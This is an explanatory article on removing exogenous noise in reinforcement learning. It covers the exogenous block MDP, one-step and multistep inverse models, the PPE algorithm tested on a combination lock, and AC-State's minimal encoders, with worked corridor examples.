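# Multistep inverse models and the removal of exogenous noise in reinforcement learning

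## The exogenous block model and inverse models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. An agent that sees through a camera receives a lot of information that has nothing to do with its actions, such as drifting clouds, passing strangers or a flickering television. Researchers call this exogenous noise. An agent that tries to keep track of all of it may need far more experience than its task requires.

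Multistep inverse models are one family of methods for removing exogenous noise. A network predicts, from two observations in the same run, possibly several steps apart, which action the agent took at the earlier one. Its summary of the image keeps information that improves the prediction and can discard the rest. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) presented what they believe is the first algorithm with guarantees under exogenous noise. They also defined a mathematical model of the problem, which papers from 2026 still use.

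The exogenous block model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a world in which an agent acts. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the next state depends only on that state and action, possibly with some randomness. A numerical reward measures how well the agent is doing. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, which may be random. An agent with a camera receives an observation, such as a million-pixel picture, rather than the state itself. The facts that produced the picture make up the latent state. An encoder is a learned function that maps an observation to a shorter description called a representation, which in the simplest case is just a label such as "cell 3".

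### A walk in the park

Efroni and colleagues give the example of an agent walking along an empty sidewalk beside a pond. The latent state consists of the agent's position on the sidewalk and a much larger part that includes the ducks, the ripples on the water, the swaying trees and the changing light. The ducks move independently of the agent and don't affect where a step forward takes it. Unlike sensor noise that is independent in each frame, their movements are correlated over time, since a duck near the left bank now will still be near it a moment later. A network can learn this pattern and waste capacity on it.

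The exogenous block Markov decision process (Ex-BMDP) turns this picture into a definition. The latent state z splits into two parts, z = (s, e), where s is the endogenous state and e the exogenous state. With a for the action and a prime for the next time step, the probability of moving from one latent state to the next factors as

T(z' | z, a) = T(s' | s, a) · T_e(e' | e)

The first factor contains no e and the second contains neither s nor a. So the ducks cannot influence the agent's position, and neither the agent's position nor its actions can influence the ducks.

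Two further conditions complete the definition. The first is the block assumption, which says that no observation can come from two different latent states. A single image therefore determines both s and e, so a perfect encoder exists, though it still has to be found. A bend in the path that hides part of the sidewalk, or fog on the lens, can break this condition. The second condition is that the initial s and e are drawn independently. If every walk from the north end began at dusk, the light would provide information about the agent's position even though it has no effect on walking. Given an independent start, Efroni and colleagues prove that s and e stay independent at every later step, as long as the agent follows an endogenous policy, which chooses actions without depending on e.

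Splitting the state this way reduces the number of values the agent needs to tell apart. Suppose a sidewalk has 20 positions and a pond has five ducks, each in one of ten places. The ducks have 100,000 possible arrangements, so the full latent state has two million values, but the agent only needs to distinguish the 20 sidewalk positions. Efroni and colleagues assume a finite number of endogenous states and put no limit on the number of exogenous ones. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this imbalance with video games. The 1993 game *Link's Awakening* came out again in 2019 with new graphics but similar gameplay, which corresponds to s, and its size grew from 8 megabytes to 5.8 gigabytes.

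The definition allows several valid splits of the same world. The whole latent state can be called endogenous, leaving e empty. Even if s must move deterministically, a lamp that blinks on a fixed cycle could belong to either s or e. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, therefore look for the encoder with the fewest endogenous states among those that fit. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), which applies the model to learning from video, also specifies the minimal endogenous state in its setup.

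### What the model keeps and what it drops

In an Ex-BMDP, s must include anything that affects the outcome of the agent's actions, even if the agent can't control it. For example, an agent without a key can't control whether other people lock a door. But "forward" takes the agent into the next room if the door is open and leaves it where it was if the door is locked. The lock must therefore be part of s rather than e, because the first factor, T(s' | s, a), doesn't depend on e. Lamb and colleagues explicitly include in the state both what the agent can control and whatever "affects the agent's control", such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. Informal summaries of the Ex-BMDP can be misread on this point. Levine and colleagues, for example, describe exogenous noise as "parts of the environment that the agent has no control over", which could be taken to include the lock.

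Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, make the distinction explicit with three kinds of variable. The controllable part y responds to actions. The part w is uncontrollable but relevant to control, because it evolves on its own but affects y. The part e is uncontrollable and irrelevant to control. Their transition rule is p(y' | y, w, a) · p(w' | w) · p(e' | e). Combining y and w into s recovers the Ex-BMDP.

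Their scheme omits a fourth kind because they consider only rewards that depend on y and w. A "do not disturb" sign on a hotel door is an example. A cleaning robot cannot change the sign, and the sign does not alter what any motor command does, but it affects whether the robot should open the door.

| Kind of variable | Example | Do actions change it? | Does it change what actions do? | Does it change which action is wanted? | Place in the Ex-BMDP |
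|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the agent's position | yes | often | often | s |
| Uncontrollable, control-relevant | a door that others lock | no | yes | often | s |
| Uncontrollable, goal-relevant | a "do not disturb" sign | no | no | yes | e |
| Irrelevant | ducks on the pond | no | no | no | e |

The last two rows fall in the same category, so an encoder that exactly meets the theory's guarantee discards the sign along with the ducks, even though Efroni and colleagues' definition lets the reward depend on the full observation, including the sign. *S-RL Toolbox* (2018), a collection of environments and metrics for learning state representations, had already noted that forward and inverse models usually encode the robot's position but not a goal that its actions do not control.

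Lamb and colleagues, like Levine and colleagues, add the assumption that s changes deterministically, so that the current s and the action determine the next s. The door in the second row violates this assumption because other people lock it at unpredictable times. It also violates their assumption that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other in a bounded number of steps, since no sequence of the agent's own actions leads from "locked" to "open". The definition of the Ex-BMDP allows such a door, but several theorems about Ex-BMDPs do not cover it.

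Whether something belongs to the endogenous state s or to the exogenous noise can also change from one moment to the next. In their park example, Efroni and colleagues count people in the background as exogenous noise, which is right as long as those people stay there. But if a passer-by may stop in the middle of the sidewalk and block it, that person's position can change the effect of "forward", so the model has to treat it as part of s.

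### The looser exogenous MDP

The word "exogenous" has an older and wider use in the same field, and the two are easy to confuse. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call a variable exogenous if it evolves regardless of the rest of the state and of the agent's actions. They do not require that it leave the rest of the state alone. In the notation used here (theirs swaps the letters), their condition reads

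T(s', e' | s, e, a) = T(s' | s, e, a) · T_e(e' | e)

The only change is the extra e in the first factor, but it is important. The leading example from Dietterich and colleagues is a mobile phone network whose controller adjusts settings to keep as few users as possible short of bandwidth. Customer demand and the weather are exogenous, even though the weather affects how much traffic a channel can carry. In Bastankhah and colleagues' terms, Dietterich's exogenous part includes both w and e, while the Ex-BMDP's includes only e.

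Dietterich and colleagues also had a different purpose. They wanted to remove uncontrolled variation from the reward signal so that learning needs fewer trials. In the smaller problem left by their decomposition, the controller still receives the exogenous state as an input.

Operations research still uses the wide sense of "exogenous". The standard example in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) is a warehouse, where the stock on hand is endogenous and customer demand is exogenous, even though demand reduces the stock. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) also separates controllable from uncontrollable variables but keeps both in the state. An Ex-BMDP allows exogenous variables to be discarded, but discarding them in the warehouse would produce an ordering policy that ignores demand. To model the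 warehouse as an Ex-BMDP, one has to include demand in s.

### Splitting too much, merging too much

An encoder for an Ex-BMDP can abstract too little or too much. Under-abstraction separates observations that differ only in exogenous noise, so one spot on the sidewalk gets a new label for every arrangement of the ducks, and the agent has to explore that spot repeatedly. Over-abstraction merges states that differ in what the agent can control. This is usually worse, because an agent that cannot tell two places apart may visit one and consider both explored.

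Efroni and colleagues review earlier common methods and find a flaw in each. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, tends to store the ducks because they take up pixels. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a divided freeway, where an autoencoder needs a separate representation for every configuration of cars on the far side of the barrier, even though none of those cars can reach the agent. An autoencoder with too little capacity can do even worse and lose the agent's position, because the noise often accounts for more of the image than the position does.

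Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish real transitions from fake ones, made by pairing observations that did not follow one another. The problem is clearest with exogenous details that never change within a run. Suppose a parked bicycle is red in one run and blue in another. A pair of images with a red bicycle before and a blue one after must be fake, so the encoder keeps the colour because it helps the classifier. Efroni and colleagues prove that for HOMER, a contrastive algorithm from 2020, the number of labels can grow with the number of exogenous states.

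Bisimulation instead merges states that yield the same rewards and lead to equivalent successors. This removes the ducks, but until the agent finds its first reward, no state has yielded any, so merging all states into one satisfies the definition. Bastankhah and colleagues add that even after the agent finds a reward, bisimulation may drop control-relevant features that don't affect that reward but that a later task may need.

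### Why predicting actions removes the noise

Inverse models need no reward and never rebuild an image. The simplest is the one-step inverse model, which predicts the action between two consecutive observations x and x'. A short calculation shows why it can ignore the ducks. Suppose the agent follows an endogenous policy π, so that it takes action a with probability π(a | s). The chance of then seeing x' is the product of three terms: T(s' | s, a), T_e(e' | e), and the probability that the latent state (s', e') produces that particular image. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the action in hindsight:

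P(a | x, x') = π(a | s) · T(s' | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s' | s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The exogenous term and the image term are the same for every action, so they cancel. What remains depends on s and s' alone, and an encoder that throws e away predicts actions as well as one that keeps it.

The condition on the policy matters. If an agent turns towards the nearest duck, its policy is π(a | s, e), and e no longer cancels because the ducks help to predict the agent's action. Bastankhah and colleagues tested representations from a multistep inverse model and found that they stopped being invariant to noise once the policy that collected the data depended even partly on it.

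The same formula shows why the encoder would keep information about the door's lock. Suppose the agent is in front of the door and chooses "forward" or "wait" with equal probability, and the next image shows that it has not moved. If the door was open, the agent must have waited, but if it was locked, the two actions are equally likely. Predicting the action well therefore requires knowing whether the door is locked, so training an encoder to predict actions encourages it to represent the lock, but not the "do not disturb" sign, which doesn't help with the prediction.

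### A corridor of five cells

One-step inverse models do have a weakness, and it is over-abstraction. Take a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with two actions, left and right. Walls close both ends, so "left" in cell 1 and "right" in cell 5 leave the agent in place. Now let the encoder report only the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3. Cells 1 and 4 both get the label 1, cells 2 and 5 both get the label 2, and cell 3 gets the label 0. These are the labels before and after each move:

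| Cell | Action left | Action right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
| 3 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 1 |
| 4 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| 5 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 |

No pair of labels occurs in both columns, so the labels before and after always determine the action. The one-step model therefore makes no errors, even though its encoder gives cells 1 and 4 the same label and does the same for cells 2 and 5. Every other possible merger causes errors, so this is the smallest encoder with perfect predictions. A bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation may carry, will select it over the correct encoder with five labels.

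The corridor is a variant of an example by Lamb and colleagues, in which six states form a ring and the one-step model merges opposite pairs. They saw the same problem on a real robot arm that moves among nine positions in a three-by-three grid, where the one-step model merged the three positions of the middle row. They then trained a small network to predict the arm's true position from the learned representation. It was right 86.75% of the time with the one-step model and 99.83% with their multistep method.

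Efroni and colleagues show how such a merger can make an exploring agent miss a state. If two states share no predecessor, no state leads to both in one step, so a one-step model can give them the same label. The agent then looks for a policy that reaches this label as reliably as possible. A deterministic policy will always arrive at the same one of the two states, so the agent counts the label as reached and leaves the other state unvisited. This can happen in a fully deterministic world with a fixed starting point. *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* (Hutter and Hansen, 2022) draws the related conclusion from this example that a one-step inverse model does not in general determine the world's forward dynamics.

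It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) varied the number of steps on three simulated tasks (moving a point mass, picking and placing an object, opening a door) and found little difference, so its experiments use one step. Those tasks had no exogenous noise. The one-step objective also allows the bad merger but does not require it, because an encoder that keeps all five cells apart predicts just as well. A network that is not pushed to compress may keep them apart simply because they look different. One-step models are still used. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains with a one-step objective in continuous spaces, without a bottleneck on the number of labels, and states that existing guarantees for multistep models do not cover its setting.

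In the corridor, one more step is enough to fix the encoder. If the agent starts in cell 2 and takes two actions, ending in cell 1 means its first action was left, and ending in cell 4 means it was right. An encoder that gives both cells the same label can do no better than chance at predicting the first action in these cases, so its loss goes up. Starting in cell 4 separates the other merged pair in the same way, because ending in cell 2 means the first action was left and ending in cell 5 means it was right. One-step and two-step predictions together separate all ten pairs of cells, so the smallest encoder that predicts as well as possible now has five labels.

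Multistep inverse models extend this to longer gaps, but they differ in what they predict. Efroni and colleagues' PPE algorithm predicts the whole path that led to an observation, while Lamb and colleagues' AC-State predicts only the first action.

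## Predicting the path taken: the PPE algorithm on a combination lock

Efroni and colleagues designed PPE, short for Predictive Path Elimination, for the Ex-BMDP. A path is a list of actions fixed in advance, such as "left, left, right", which the agent carries out regardless of what it sees. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H, and then the world returns to its start. PPE sends the agent along many paths and trains a classifier to predict the path from the last image alone. If the classifier can't tell two paths apart, they probably end in the same place, and PPE deletes one of them.

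### A path to every state

An agent that knows nothing about the reward can still prepare for it by learning a policy cover, which is a set of policies that together reach every state. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) defines policy covers using η(s), the highest probability with which any policy reaches state s. An α-policy cover contains, for every s, a policy that reaches s with probability at least α · η(s).

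Efroni and colleagues use a difference instead of the ratio, so the best policy in the cover may fall short of the maximum by a small fixed amount. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019), which introduced block MDPs without exogenous noise, also guarantees an additive cover. Unlike a multiplicative cover, an additive one can leave out rare states. For example, if the allowance is 1 in 1,000, it can leave out a state that no policy reaches with probability above 1 in 1,000.

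A cover can be small even when exogenous noise creates many latent states. The park had two million latent states, counting the ducks, but 20 paths can cover all of them at a given time step, one for each position on the sidewalk. No policy can make a particular arrangement of ducks more likely, and watching the ducks doesn't help the agent reach a position more reliably. So the policy that is best at reaching a position is also best at reaching it with the ducks in any given arrangement.

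Once the agent has a cover, it can learn to maximise a reward supplied later. HOMER, the contrastive algorithm of Misra and colleagues, starts with the last step and works backwards. To learn what to do at step t, the agent follows a randomly chosen policy from the cover up to that step, tries a random action, and then follows the policies it has already learned for the later steps. Because the cover reaches every state, the agent gets practice in all of them. PPE can use a cover in the same way, or it can build a map of the endogenous states and plan on that, though such a map is not enough if rewards depend on the exogenous state.

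### One round of the algorithm

Microsoft's *PPE*, an introduction to the algorithm for general readers, compares it to breadth-first search, the method of exploring a maze by visiting everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. Round h of PPE deals with the states that the agent can reach in h actions:

1. Extend every path kept from the previous round by every possible action. In the first round the candidates are simply the single actions.
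2. Pick one of the n candidates at random, each with equal probability, and follow it to the end. Record the last image together with the number of the path. Repeat this many times.
3. Train a classifier on these records. For each image it gives a probability to each of the n candidates.
4. For each pair of candidates, take the absolute difference between their two probabilities on every recorded image, and average over the images. This is the prediction gap.
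5. If the gap is at most 5/(8n), delete one path of the pair.

Suppose there are three candidate paths. Paths 1 and 2 both end at the bench, and path 3 ends at the bridge. An image from the bench is equally likely to have come from path 1 or path 2, so the ideal classifier outputs (1/2, 1/2, 0). For an image from the bridge, it outputs (0, 0, 1). Paths 1 and 2 get the same probability on every image, so their gap is 0.

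For paths 1 and 3, the difference is 1/2 on bench images and 1 on bridge images. Two of the three paths lead to the bench, so two thirds of the images show it, and the gap is 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3. The threshold for three candidates is 5/24, or about 0.21. PPE therefore deletes path 2 and keeps paths 1 and 3.

The surviving paths also define the encoder, which labels each image with the number of the most probable surviving path. All bench images therefore get the label 1, and all bridge images get the label 3. None of these steps needs a reward or a human label.

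The corridor of five cells shows what happens over several rounds. Let the agent always start in cell 2. After one action it is in cell 1 or cell 3, and PPE keeps both paths. The second round has four candidates:

| Path | Ends in cell | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1 | keep |
| left, right | 2 | keep |
| right, left | 2 | delete |
| right, right | 4 | keep |

Cells 1 and 4, which the smallest one-step encoder merged, now have different labels because different paths lead to them. The third round extends each of the three remaining paths with each of the two actions, giving six candidates rather than the eight possible paths of length three. PPE keeps four, which end in cells 1, 2, 3 and 5. By the tenth round there are 1,024 possible paths, but no round has more than ten candidates, because PPE keeps at most one path to each of the five cells and each path has two extensions.

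PPE trains a new classifier in every round, so its labels for step 2 and step 3 are separate. The procedure does not link "cell 1 after two steps" with "cell 1 after three steps", so the agent has several labels for the same place. This is harmless for exploration within a fixed horizon.

### Why the ducks drop out

The argument that made one-step inverse models ignore exogenous noise also works for whole paths. It relies on s and e staying independent after the start. If they are independent at one step and the agent follows a fixed path, the probability of the next pair is

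P(s', e') = [Σ_s P(s) · T(s' | s, a)] · [Σ_e P(e) · T_e(e' | e)]

which is again a product of a term for s' and a term for e'. Repeating the argument extends it to the end of the path. Only the first bracket contains the action, so the path affects where the agent ends up but not what the ducks are doing.

Now take an image x that comes from the latent state (s, e), which is unique by the block assumption. Write P(s | i) for the probability that path i ends in s, and q(x | s, e) for the probability that the latent state produces this particular image. Then

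P(x | path i) = q(x | s, e) · P(e) · P(s | i)

The agent chose each path with equal probability, so Bayes' rule gives

P(path i | x) = P(s | i) / Σ_j P(s | j)

The image term and the exogenous term are the same for every path, so they cancel. An ideal classifier therefore produces the same output for all images of the bench, regardless of the light or the ducks. This result is exact and holds however complicated the exogenous noise is and however long it stays correlated.

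As with one-step models, the cancellation requires an endogenous policy. PPE always meets this condition because its agent follows a fixed list of actions and so can't react to the ducks.

HOMER loses the cancellation at a different point. Its contrastive classifier judges whether a transition (x, a, x') is real or has a last observation taken from another transition. The best classifier depends on how much likelier x' is after x and a than it is overall. Applied to an Ex-BMDP, with ρ for the overall frequencies of s' and e' in the data, this ratio becomes

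[T(s' | s, a) / ρ(s')] · [T_e(e' | e) / ρ(e')]

The image term is gone, but the second factor remains. It equals 1 if the noise is independent from one frame to the next, so HOMER ignores such noise too. But if a lamp is on half the time and changes in one step out of ten, the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when the lamp stays the same and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when it changes. The classifier therefore predicts better if its encoder records the lamp's state. Ten such lamps have 1,024 patterns to distinguish, so HOMER needs 1,024 times as many labels and trains a policy for each label.

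### What the guarantee says

Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PPE finds a policy cover with at most S paths for each time step after a number of episodes of order

S² A² H · ln(|F| S A H / δ)

Here S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions, and F the set of classifiers PPE chooses from. *Provably Filtering Exogenous Distractors using Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, the conference version of the paper, stresses that this bound does not depend directly on the number of possible observations or exogenous states.

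The squares come from the prediction gap. Putting the formula for P(path i | x) into the definition of the gap gives

gap(i, j) = (1/n) · Σ_s |P(s | i) − P(s | j)|

If every action has one certain result, the sum is 0 when two paths end in the same state and 2 when they don't. The gap is then either 0 or 2/n, as in the example with the bench. The nonzero gap shrinks as the number of candidates n grows, so the classifier's average error has to stay well below 1/n. That error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so one round takes on the order of n² episodes. There are at most SA candidates in a round and H rounds, so the total is on the order of S²A²H episodes. Doubling the number of actions therefore roughly quadruples the number of episodes.

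The word "directly" matters because noise can still affect the bound by making the images harder to read. A classifier that recognises a bench in fog, at dusk and behind a crowd may have to come from a richer class than one that recognises it on a blank background, and a richer class makes ln |F| larger. The effect is mild, since squaring the number of classifiers only doubles ln |F|.

### What the assumptions buy

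The guarantee requires the endogenous dynamics to be nearly deterministic. In every state, each action must have one usual result, and the probability of any other result may be at most 1/(4SH). The starting state must be equally predictable. For a sidewalk with S = 20 positions and a horizon of H = 40 steps, the probability of an unusual result may be at most 1 in 3,200. Robots that slip or get pushed will often fail to meet this condition.

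The first effect of this condition is to keep small gaps distinguishable from large ones. Over a whole episode, the chance that anything unusual happens is at most 1/(4S). With at least two endogenous states, the sum in the gap formula is then at most 1/4 for two paths that should end in the same state and at least 3/2 for two that shouldn't. The threshold corresponds to a sum of 5/8, which lies between these values and leaves some room for classifier errors.

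The second is to make it safe to build long paths from short ones. In a deterministic world, any route to a new state passes through some state one step earlier. PPE already has a path to that earlier state, so adding the right action completes the route. Misra and colleagues point out that this fails when actions have random results. Suppose that from the start:

- action 1 leads to room A or room B with equal probability;
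- action 2 leads to room A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a dead end;
- action 3 leads to room B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a dead end.

From either room, A or B, "forward" leads to a hall. Action 2 is the best way to reach A and action 3 is the best way to reach B, but action 1 is the best way to reach the hall because it gets there every time. An algorithm that keeps only the best path to each room discards action 1, so its paths reach the hall with probability at most 0.6. HOMER avoids this by optimising the whole policy again for each new state instead of extending an old one.

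Other multistep inverse models compare an earlier observation with a later one. PPE's classifier needs only the later image, because every episode starts in the same endogenous state. If episodes began in random cells of the corridor, "left, left" could end in any of three cells, and one path would no longer correspond to one state.

The third assumption, realizability, is that F contains the ideal classifier for every set of candidates that PPE may encounter. Without it, the predictions may not get closer to the formula above even with more data. For example, if the network can't represent the difference between two benches that look alike, the gap between the paths to them may fall below the threshold, and PPE will delete a path that it needs. The proof also assumes that training finds the best classifier in F. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, but it is a common simplification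 in the field, also used in HOMER's analysis.

HOMER's guarantee has different limits from PPE's. It covers random dynamics and a random start, but only without a separate exogenous state. One term of its bound is N⁸A⁴H/η_min³, where N is the number of labels and η_min is η(s) for the hardest-to-reach state. Misra and colleagues did not try to find the smallest exponents in the related analysis of their oracle version, and HOMER's bound is only an upper limit on what it needs. Even so, ten blinking lamps would multiply N by 1,024 and this term by about 10²⁴, before counting the effect on η_min. The lamps would change PPE's bound only through ln |F|.

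*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* had relied on different conditions. Its algorithm needs more episodes as the hardest state to reach becomes rarer and as a "separability margin" shrinks. This margin measures how easily the algorithm can tell states apart by how the agent arrived in them.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles exogenous noise without requiring near-determinism, allowing any random dynamics for the endogenous state. However, the agent needs a local simulator, which lets it return to a situation it has already seen and try again from there. The correlation of the noise must also decay over time. Passing ducks may satisfy this condition, but a parked bicycle whose colour stays the same for the whole episode does not, although PPE can handle it.

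### The combination lock

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock, a chain of steps at each of which only the right action lets the agent continue. Any other action sends it into a dead branch from which it can't return. Misra and colleagues had used such a lock to test HOMER, with misleading rewards along the way and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that random actions would find the best reward.

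The combination lock used to test PPE had ten actions, horizons from 5 to 40, and exogenous noise added to the observations. Random actions open the lock with probability 10⁻⁵ at horizon 5 and 10⁻⁴⁰ at horizon 40. Each algorithm had at most 500,000 episodes. At horizon 5, random guessing would open the lock about five times in that many episodes, so success there is weak evidence of an algorithm's ability. At horizon 10, the expected number of successes from guessing falls to 0.00005.

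The lock has two live branches and a dead one, so PPE needs to keep at most three paths per step. Extending each path with each of the ten actions gives at most 30 candidates for the next step, and this limit doesn't grow with depth. PPE therefore solves a series of small classification problems instead of searching 10⁴⁰ combinations.

PPE solved the lock, and as Microsoft summarises the experiments, it outperformed the earlier methods. The methods it was up against have different weaknesses:

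- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm that shifts a policy towards actions that have paid off. On a long lock nothing pays off until the agent finds the combination, so PPO has almost nothing to learn from.
- PPO with RND (random network distillation) adds a bonus for observations that look unfamiliar. This encourages exploration, but changing noise can make a familiar state look new.
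- HOMER does explore systematically, and the lock without exogenous noise was its own showcase. With correlated noise it failed, as the extra factor in its classifier would lead one to expect.
- Bisimulation failed as well, since it has nothing to tell states apart by until the agent finds a reward.

The remaining comparison was with a one-step inverse model. After the first step, each live branch can be reached only from itself, so states in different live branches share no predecessor and the model can merge them. This failure to separate states is over-abstraction by Efroni and colleagues' own definition, though they call it "under-abstraction" at one point.

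An agent could open the lock even if its encoder mislabelled a few states in the dead branch, so Efroni and colleagues also measured decoding accuracy, which is how often the encoder identifies the true endogenous state. They did this with 100 dimensions of exogenous noise. If each dimension were only on or off, there would be about 10³⁰ noise patterns, far too many for the encoder to memorise. PPE still recovered the endogenous state, in line with the theory.

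The second environment was a visual grid of seven by seven cells, where the aim was to recover a map of the endogenous states and where each action leads from each of them. Such a map can be wrong because the encoder puts an image in the wrong state, or because a transition between correctly identified states is wrong. A wrong transition matters to an agent that plans with the map, even if the encoder labels every image correctly. In Microsoft's illustration of the task, an agent goes round a pond to reach a slice of pizza while two ducks swim about. The map that PPE should recover contains the agent's positions but not the ducks.

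These experiments are a good check on the theory's central claim, since several of the other methods failed for reasons the theory identifies. They are a much weaker guide to how PPE would perform elsewhere, because the lock and the grid both have simple endogenous dynamics and let the agent start again after each episode, and every image contains all the information the agent needs. Microsoft's list of open questions includes performance on real-world problems, the near-determinism assumption, and the need to collect a large dataset in each round before the agent improves.

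The same list includes settings where the agent has a single long episode. PPE compares paths from a common start, so the agent must be reset to that start after each attempt, possibly hundreds of thousands of times. Resetting is easy in a simulator but a serious obstacle for a physical robot. Later algorithms removed the requirement.

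## Predicting the first action: AC-State on a robot arm, in mazes and in a house

Lamb and colleagues designed AC-State, short for Agent Control-Endogenous State, for an agent that has one unbroken run with no resets. In the simplest version, the agent acts at random and records each observation with the action that followed. A network then learns from pairs of observations in this record to predict the first action the agent took after the earlier observation, but not the rest of the path.

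Unlike PPE, AC-State trains one encoder for the whole run, so a cell in the corridor has the same label whenever the agent visits it. But its theory is weaker, because it covers only the case of unlimited data and perfect training and gives no upper bound on how much experience the agent needs.

### Guessing the first move

Let f be the encoder, and let x_t and x_{t+k} be two observations k steps apart. The loss for this pair is

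−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)

where P is the predicted probability of a_t, the action the agent actually took. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it rises as the probability falls. Training picks t at random from the run and k at random from 1 to a maximum K, then adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to reduce the average loss.

Over more than one step, the first action is often uncertain even for the best possible predictor. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 of the five-cell corridor and takes three random actions, each left (L) or right (R):

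| Final cell | Paths that lead there | Probability that the first action was left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLL, LRL, RLL | 2/3 |
| 2 | LLR | 1 |
| 3 | LRR, RLR, RRL | 1/3 |
| 5 | RRR | 0 |

A predictor that ignores the final cell has an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Knowing the final cell lowers it to 0.48. If the encoder gives cells 1 and 3 the same label, the best prediction for both is fifty-fifty, and the average loss rises to 0.52. So the loss is lower when the encoder keeps the two cells apart, even though neither cell determines the first action.

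The predictor also has to be given k. Levine and colleagues show what can go wrong if it is given only an upper limit on k. In their example, one action leads to the target state directly and the other leads there in two steps. If a lamp in the scene switches on or off at every step, comparing the lamp in the two images reveals whether the agent took one step or two, and therefore which action it chose. An encoder that records the lamp would then predict the action better than one that ignores it, even though the encoder is meant to discard such noise. When k is supplied, recording the lamp doesn't improve the prediction.

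### The smallest encoder that predicts as well

An encoder can reach a low loss without removing noise. One that copies the entire image, including the ducks, predicts actions as well as any other because it discards nothing. Lamb and colleagues therefore define the ideal encoder as one with the fewest labels among all encoders that reach the lowest possible loss. The project page, *Guaranteed Discovery of Controllable Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, describes the method as "predicting actions from observations with the smallest possible representation".

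Nobody can search through all possible neural networks this way, so Lamb and colleagues approximate the second stage with two standard devices at the end of the encoder:

- A variational information bottleneck adds random noise to the encoder's output and penalises outputs that stray from a fixed bell curve. Carrying information through the noise therefore has a cost. Information about the agent's position is worth the cost because it improves the prediction. Information about the ducks isn't.
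- Vector quantization keeps a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors, and replaces each output with the nearest vector on the list. The number of that vector becomes the label, so two images that land on the same vector look identical to the predictor.

The second device alone would give discrete labels, but Lamb and colleagues found that adding the first made it easier to learn a compact set. They add the penalties for both to the prediction loss and train everything at once.

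In the two-stage ideal, the encoder never gives up accuracy for fewer labels, but the combined loss can favour a slightly worse prediction if it lowers the penalty enough. Lamb and colleagues could have reduced the weight of the penalties to guard against this, but did not find it necessary. Training may also produce more labels than needed, since nothing forces it to find the fewest. Researchers also have to choose the codebook size in advance, usually without knowing how many endogenous states there are.

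### Two halves of a proof

The first part of the proof shows that the correct encoder reaches the lowest possible loss. The second part is meant to show that no encoder that makes fewer distinctions can reach it.

The first half repeats the calculation for the one-step model over a longer gap. Let s' now be the endogenous state after k steps, and let P(s' | s, a, k) be the probability of reaching it from s if the first action is a and the policy chooses the others. Under an endogenous policy π, Bayes' rule gives

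P(a | x_t, x_{t+k}; k) = π(a | s) · P(s' | s, a, k) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s' | s, b, k)

The exogenous term and the image term cancel as before, so an encoder that outputs only the endogenous state loses no accuracy in predicting the first action. The cancellation again requires an endogenous policy, so it may not hold for data recorded by people or older controllers.

The second half of the proof uses induction on the number of steps to rule out encoders that merge too much. In the one-step case, two different next states reached from the same state must result from different actions, because the endogenous dynamics are deterministic. The correct predictions for them differ, so merging the two would raise the loss.

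Now suppose the argument already works for any two states that the agent can reach from a common starting point in exactly h steps. Take two target states that it can reach from s in exactly h + 1 steps, and consider where the agent may be after its first action. There are two possibilities:

- From one of these places, the agent can reach both targets in the remaining h steps. Then the previous round of the argument has already separated them.
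- No such place exists. Then a first action that can lead to one target can never lead to the other in the time left, so the correct predictions differ and a merger would raise the loss.

Predicting only the first action is enough, which is a little surprising. The agent's later actions can be random or follow a plan, as long as they don't depend on the noise and every reachable state remains a possible outcome. A different policy changes the best predictions, but the argument for distinguishing two states still holds.

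Lamb and colleagues published this proof in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, but its last step wrongly assumes that every state can be reached from every other in exactly D steps, where D is the diameter. The diameter only guarantees a path of at most D steps. Levine and colleagues corrected the second half in 2024, showing that some worlds need a much larger K and that no K is enough for periodic ones. The original claim holds if the agent can stay put in at least one state, since it can then use up spare steps by waiting there.

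Levine and colleagues also found that the correct encoder may not be unique, although Lamb and colleagues write as if it were. For example, an agent might be able to either stay in its room or move to the only other one, while a lamp alternates between on and off at every step. One encoder gives each room its own label. Another gives the label 1 to "room A, lamp on" and "room B, lamp off", and the label 2 to the other two combinations, so staying always changes the label and moving never does. This second encoder also has two labels and deterministic dynamics, and it predicts actions equally well, but its label for each room depends on the lamp.

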